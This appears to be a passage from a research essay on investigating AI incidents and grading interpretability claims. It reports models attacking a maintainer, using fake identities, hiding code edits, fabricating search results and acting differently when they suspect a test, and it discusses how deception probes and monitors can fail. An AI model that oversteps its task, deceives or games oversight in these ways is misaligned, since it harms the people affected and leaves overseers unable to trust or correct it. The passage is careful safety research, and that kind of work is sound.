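Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

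After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

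Mythos 5's answers show that it had enough information to work out that it was harming someone, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge. The question may have prompted a judgment that the model never made while it was working. In runs where models attacked, their written reasoning considered harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Researchers could look for a representation of the maintainer as a real person both when the model answers the question and when it attacks. If it is present in both, they could strengthen or suppress it during the attack to see whether the model's behavior changes.

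The model's errors are better evidence of bias. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is almost no evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were unbiased, some would probably have favored the opposite conclusion. The researchers say that their evidence "supports the hypothesis" of motivated reasoning. They define this as reasoning that wrongly concludes that the model's approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. That definition does not require the model to know that its reasoning is biased.

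Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside AISI's investigation, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That wording may be too strong if the model believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise, since lying to a character would be closer to playing a part. The edited reruns support the wording better than the original transcript does, because they gave the model clear information that the maintainer was real.

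A weakness of the reruns is that they really were simulations, so a model that said so was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognized the simulation too often. They also think Claude Opus 5.5 may have refrained from attacking partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Suspicion of a test makes good behavior harder to interpret, but it is also some evidence of knowledge, since a model that holds back because it thinks someone is checking its alignment presumably knows which action the checkers would object to.

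### Whether researchers can establish a model's motives

Many motives can produce the same action, and a human investigator would not think of some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 once made up search results after researchers inserted false, defamatory stories about Anthropic into the real ones. Closer examination showed that the model had treated the stories as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack a model, which its training had taught it to ignore. Its behavior had initially looked like deception to protect the company.

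Model forensics researchers answer that rival motives predict different behavior in changed situations, as in the Kimi case, and that investigators can test many such situations. They also rely on agreement between methods, which is weaker evidence when the methods can fail for the same reason. Written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions are both reliable only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, as Anthropic acknowledges. Reruns with edited text don't depend on self-reports, so they are a more independent check. A capable misaligned model would still be hard to expose, because it could choose actions it could explain innocently.

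A deeper objection is that models may have no stable, human-like motives. A model might hold a belief at one position in a text but not at another, or one part of the network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. Some evidence from Mythos 5 fits this picture. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. It would be unusual for a person who meant to respect the limits to forget them three turns later, or for one who meant to ignore them to stop when reminded.

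*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats motives as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behavior across many situations. On this view, calling Kimi lazy means that how much effort a task requires predicts when Kimi will take shortcuts. The description doesn't depend on whether Kimi has feelings, and it is wrong if the prediction fails on new tasks. For Mythos 5, a tendency to continue whatever it has been doing predicts the effect of the reminders better than either respect or contempt for the rules.

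This is a reasonable way to keep claims about motives testable, but it works better for a model's general tendencies than for a single action. A model that usually avoids effort might still have taken one shortcut because it misread its instructions. "Knew" needs a similar definition. Researchers might say that a model knew an action was unwanted if information about its developers' wishes was available to it, affected its other choices, and did not prevent this one. By that standard, the DO NOT ATTACK reruns come closer to misalignment than anything in the original transcripts, although they include only 3 attacks in 25 attempts.

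Critics can also object that developers investigate their own products. A company has an interest in concluding that its model's behavior was a mistake, and Anthropic's first account of its incidents was the mildest it gave. Others suspect the opposite bias, that companies exaggerate "rogue" AI to advertise its power or to win regulation that hurts their competitors. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who rejects the idea of a conspiracy but thinks OpenAI tried to present one of its own incidents as a success.

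Outside investigators partly address this problem. AISI published its own findings, but it had run the test that went wrong, so it also had an interest in how people explained the incident. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident. Anyone can now check Anthropic's interpretation of what the model wrote and did in that session, but they would need the model's activations to check what the autoencoder's explanations revealed.

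## How findings should be graded and worded

Anthropic later acknowledged that its first account of its models' break-ins overstated the evidence about what the models believed. Two audits from 2026 suggest that published interpretability research often overstates its results in a similar way, though neither measures the problem precisely.

### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder. Probes and the phrase "is decodable from" are on the association rung. Activation patching is on the intervention rung. Words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are on the counterfactual rung. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

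Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supported (confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of all scored claims and two rungs for 12.4%. Gaps were as common in the abstracts as elsewhere in the papers (about 53% in both), so lack of space does not explain them. On average, 64% of the claims in papers on circuits had a gap, compared with 35% in papers on practical applications.

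These figures depend heavily on the coder. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding under human supervision, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it from a fixed prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, the latter below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and was only 42% when Opus 4.5 repeated the coding. Joshi and colleagues call 47% to 54% the robust range, but it reflects just one change to the coding rules. A fairer summary would be "between a third and two thirds".

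The coding rules also count "may encode" as "encodes", because the aim was to measure what a reader could take from a sentence, not what its writer meant. The rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. If a researcher writes that a model encodes a property because a probe can predict it, the claim is two rungs above its evidence by the coding rules and on the same rung by the checklist. This inconsistency supports Joshi and colleagues' broader point that the field has no settled vocabulary, and it is a good reason to state the level of a claim outright instead of relying on a verb.

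Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that swapping activations does not work through a dormant pathway. A single coder examined ten papers. None had a section listing its assumptions, six discussed some of them, and four did not mention any. Five papers treated a score, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behavior, as enough to support a causal claim, and three more did so in part. The other two were about how such scores can fail.

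Two coders then examined 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. Lin and Liu stress that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, but the coders could hardly have found one in an abstract, so the evidence on this point comes from the first ten papers. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, since clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to spot. But unclear coding rules or overly short abstracts could also explain it.

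Loose claims make results hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn a type of algebra. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare the results directly.

### What the proposed grades measure

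The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven entries. Researchers write down what they measured, which rung their method reaches and which rung their claim requires. If the claim requires a higher rung than the method reaches, they must run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim. They also list the alternative explanations they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and the scope of the claim, such as "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement".

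This grading scheme would catch many overstatements with little extra work. But it gives a careful ablation and a careless one the same grade, and its checklist has no entry for intent. It also lets researchers call a feature "deception" even when they list "failed tests" as an alternative explanation they have not ruled out.

Lin and Liu's rule requires researchers to give reasons for their claims rather than rank them on a scale. The abstract must make clear whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text must list the assumptions. Researchers must test each important assumption, show how the result changes without it, or state what finding would count against it. They must also discuss how much of the conclusion would remain if the assumptions failed. In the invented case of the false test report, researchers might assume that suppressing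 the "deception" feature does not just make the model report failures more often in general. They could test this assumption on tasks where every test passed.

Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claim, which answers the objection that much interpretability work is engineering and not causal science. But the exemption also gives researchers a reason to word their findings vaguely. "The feature is involved in false reporting" sounds causal to most readers, but its writer could defend it as a description. Lin and Liu recognize another risk, that the sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to watch for it.

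An evidence profile grades a representation separately on three questions: how reliably it predicts a behavior, whether changing it changes the behavior, and whether its label is specific enough. These questions correspond closely to the readability, effect and identity levels. If a "deception" feature passes steering and ablation tests but then turns out to be just as active in honest reports of failed tests, only the third grade changes. The profile doesn't cover single actions or intent.

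Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, do grade claims about single events. They designed their scheme for incidents in which several AI agents, perhaps from different companies, cause harm together. Their four tiers limit what investigators may claim:

| Tier | Evidence | What investigators may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the records | Nothing yet; it is only a hypothesis |
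| E1 | Sealed records, with proof that nobody altered or removed entries | What the records contain, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns that remove a suspected cause | That it caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent records from another organization | Which person or company the agent was acting for |

The tiers apply to agents and the people behind them, so an investigation could reach E3 without anyone looking inside a model. No one has built the system, which Sardianos and colleagues present as an architecture with several open problems.

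Their most useful idea for interpretability is that preparation limits what investigators can later claim. If a company kept no sealed records, every finding stays at E0, whatever the investigators do afterwards. Causal claims also depend on records that make a rerun possible, including the model version, the random seed and everything that outside tools returned. Developers making contribution claims about their own models would need to save much the same records before an incident. In their grading, an agent's account of its own reasoning is also excluded from the causal evidence and treated as something to explain.

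Other proposals grade the method or the research process. Barez and colleagues suggest testing interpretability methods together on five dimensions, including stability and completeness, because the methods currently use metrics that can't be compared. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene with proper controls, and then test the claim on unfamiliar data.

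### Evidence and wording for each level

None of these schemes covers all five levels of claim. The table below covers them for the invented test report, and the figures in its last column are also invented.

| Level | Competing proposition | Least evidence needed | Usual false step | Wording this would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | On new reports, the probe does no better than the baseline. | New examples, and a baseline that sees only the test log and the report | Writing "represents" for "decodable" | "A probe separates false reports from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.80 for a classifier that reads the text." |
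| Identity | The feature stands for failed tests, or something else that accompanies deception. | Cases in which the label and its main rivals predict different results | Naming a feature after the examples used to find it | "The feature follows deception, not failed tests or bad news, in the cases we compared." |
| Effect | An equally large change in another direction does as much. | Interventions on a stated set of inputs, with matched controls | Writing "the mechanism" for "a component that matters" | "Ablating the feature made 30% of the false reports in this set truthful. Ablating random directions changed none." |
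| Contribution | The feature played no part in this report. | Reruns of this episode with the feature changed, and with control edits | Applying an average effect to one case | "Lowering the feature cut false reports in reruns of this session from 80% to 20%, and control edits did not. It probably helped produce this one." |
| Intent | The model made a mistake, or thought a false report was wanted. | Reruns that change what the model has reason to believe about its users' wishes | Inferring a motive from a feature's label | "The model still reported falsely when told that engineers would rely on the report. This favors deliberate falsehood over misunderstanding." |

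The third column gives only the minimum evidence. For example, if an ablation at the effect level changes nothing, researchers also need to check for backup components before writing that the model does not use the feature.

The hidden edit in Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly the wording of a single finding can outgrow the evidence. Anthropic could describe what it found in at least four ways:

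1. A feature associated with concealed actions was active while the model wrote the line that switched on its exploit.
2. The model represented its edit as concealment.
3. A representation of concealment led the model to hide its edit.
4. The model meant to deceive its developers.

The first sentence reports a reading, and the evidence supports it as written. It would be more informative with the rate at which the feature is active when a model changes a configuration file openly. The second is an identity claim. Several readings support it, but evidence from near misses, such as sessions in which a user asks the model to remove temporary code, would strengthen it. The third is a contribution claim, and Anthropic reported no causal test of this episode. The fourth would also require evidence that the model knew its developers did not want the edit hidden.

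Anthropic wrote that the model was aware that its actions were deceptive. This claim is stronger than the second sentence, because a model can represent concealment without recognizing that it is deceiving anyone. It is weaker than the fourth, because the awareness may not have influenced the edit. A more careful report might read: "Features and descriptions related to concealment were active while the model wrote code that would delete itself. This is evidence that the model represented the code as a way to hide the change, and not only as routine cleanup. We have not tested whether changing these features would have changed the code."

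### Forensic reporting rules for findings about models

That wording follows the rules forensic scientists apply to DNA evidence. They name the level of the propositions, state the alternative, and avoid applying the strength of evidence at one level to propositions at a higher level.

Naming the level of a finding means avoiding words that fit several levels, such as "involved in", "linked to" and "underlies". The word "contact" is ambiguous in the same way in a DNA report. For example, "A deception feature was involved in the false report" could mean that the feature was active, that it affects such reports on average, or that it helped produce this one.

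A report should give the strongest alternative explanation that the researchers considered and explain how the finding bears on it. Calling a finding "consistent with" one explanation is not enough, because it may be consistent with others too. An active "deception" feature, for example, is consistent with deliberate lying, with a misread instruction, and with a model that was merely reading about failed tests. If the finding is about equally likely under both the proposed explanation and the alternative, the report should state that the finding does not distinguish between them.

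When researchers call evidence strong or weak, they can name the claim it is for, so that readers don't assume the same strength for other claims. For example, "strong evidence that the feature responds to deception, and no evidence on whether it affected this report" is harder to misread than "strong evidence of deception", which readers may apply to whichever claim interests them.

Null results need equally careful wording. Sardianos and colleagues would report a failed search for a cause as "no cause found" within the limits of the search, "never exoneration". A comparable statement about a feature would be, "Mean ablation at layer 20 did not change the report. We did not test other layers or possible backup mechanisms."

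### Does a useful monitor need any of this?

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind might regard much of this grading as unnecessary. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it has given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks and now works directly on problems that matter for safety. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when these fail. On this view, a probe that catches deceptive reports is a success even if nobody knows exactly what it detects.

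This is largely right for a monitor that only picks transcripts for human review, since a readability claim is enough for that use. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and others, on probes in production systems, as a model of careful wording. Kramár and others write that probes "may be promising" and also that they "fail to generalise", without describing what the model computes. Applied papers also had the fewest overstated claims in the audit, perhaps because their authors had less need to explain a mechanism.

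Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail in real use. They point to SAE probes that failed on data unlike the data they were trained on. Lan and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who claims a model "steers well" must first define "well" and then check whether the benchmark resembled the situations in which people later used the model.

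Suppose a company monitors a model with a "deception" probe that really detects failed tests. If 90% of the deceptive reports in the probe's evaluation set follow a failed test, the probe catches 90% of them. If only 30% do in real use, it catches 30%. The company could discover the drop by testing the probe regularly on fresh transcripts, without knowing what the probe detects. But someone would have to find and label the deceptive reports the probe had missed, which is hard when the model is good at deceiving. With evidence about what the probe detects, the company would have learned of the problem sooner.

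The pragmatic argument does not apply to incident reports, because a high score on a proxy task cannot replace evidence about the incident itself.

### Quality within a level, and the risk of false precision

A single scale can hide large differences in quality. In Kompella and Mahajan's experiments, the harm axis had a strong effect and the refusal axis appeared to have none. Both findings are at the same level, although the second comes from only five trials. A well-tested probe can also be far better science than a contribution claim based on one crude edit, but readers may take the levels as a ranking with contribution claims at the top.

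One way to grade a finding is by the weakest part of its evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a page on a website that does not name its authors, proposes this for claims about circuits. A claim with an impressive intervention but an unreliable measurement stays in the lowest of five tiers. This prevents strong evidence from making up for weak evidence, but readers can't tell from the grade alone which part was weak. The page's proposed format partly solves this by listing the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope.

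Reports would be clearer if they gave level and quality separately. GRADE, a precedent from medicine that Lan and colleagues also cite, rates how certain the evidence for a finding is and lowers the rating for faults such as imprecise or inconsistent results. A report on a feature could read "effect claim, low certainty: one model, five trials, no matched control".

To help people weigh claims, Lan and colleagues suggest software that would combine evidence into scores between 0 and 1 and convert them into letter grades for humans to verify. *Verdicts* rejects such scores because a validity of 0.73 implies a precision the evidence does not have. The same criticism applies to a likelihood ratio for contribution or intent when nobody knows how often the feature is active in comparable episodes.

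This is a good reason not to invent precise numbers, but some numbers are well founded. Researchers can sample many inputs and interventions, so they can report ordinary confidence intervals for effects. If ablation makes 60 of 200 false reports truthful, the 95% interval is about 24% to 37%. Asiaee has developed intervals for such experiments that remain valid even if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

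When the rates are unknown, a range can still be informative. Suppose researchers believe that a "deception" feature is active in 90% of the false reports it helps produce, but know only that it is active in somewhere between 30% and 80% of other false reports. The likelihood ratio for contribution then lies between

$$\frac{0.90}{0.80} \approx 1.1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.90}{0.30} = 3.$$

The exact value is uncertain, but an active feature is weak evidence of contribution at any value in this range. If the plausible values ran from 1 to 1,000, it would be better to give no number and describe the experiment that would narrow the range. For models that nobody can rerun reliably, such as those whose providers change them without notice, Sardianos and colleagues would likewise withhold the causal tier "rather than report a meaningless interval".
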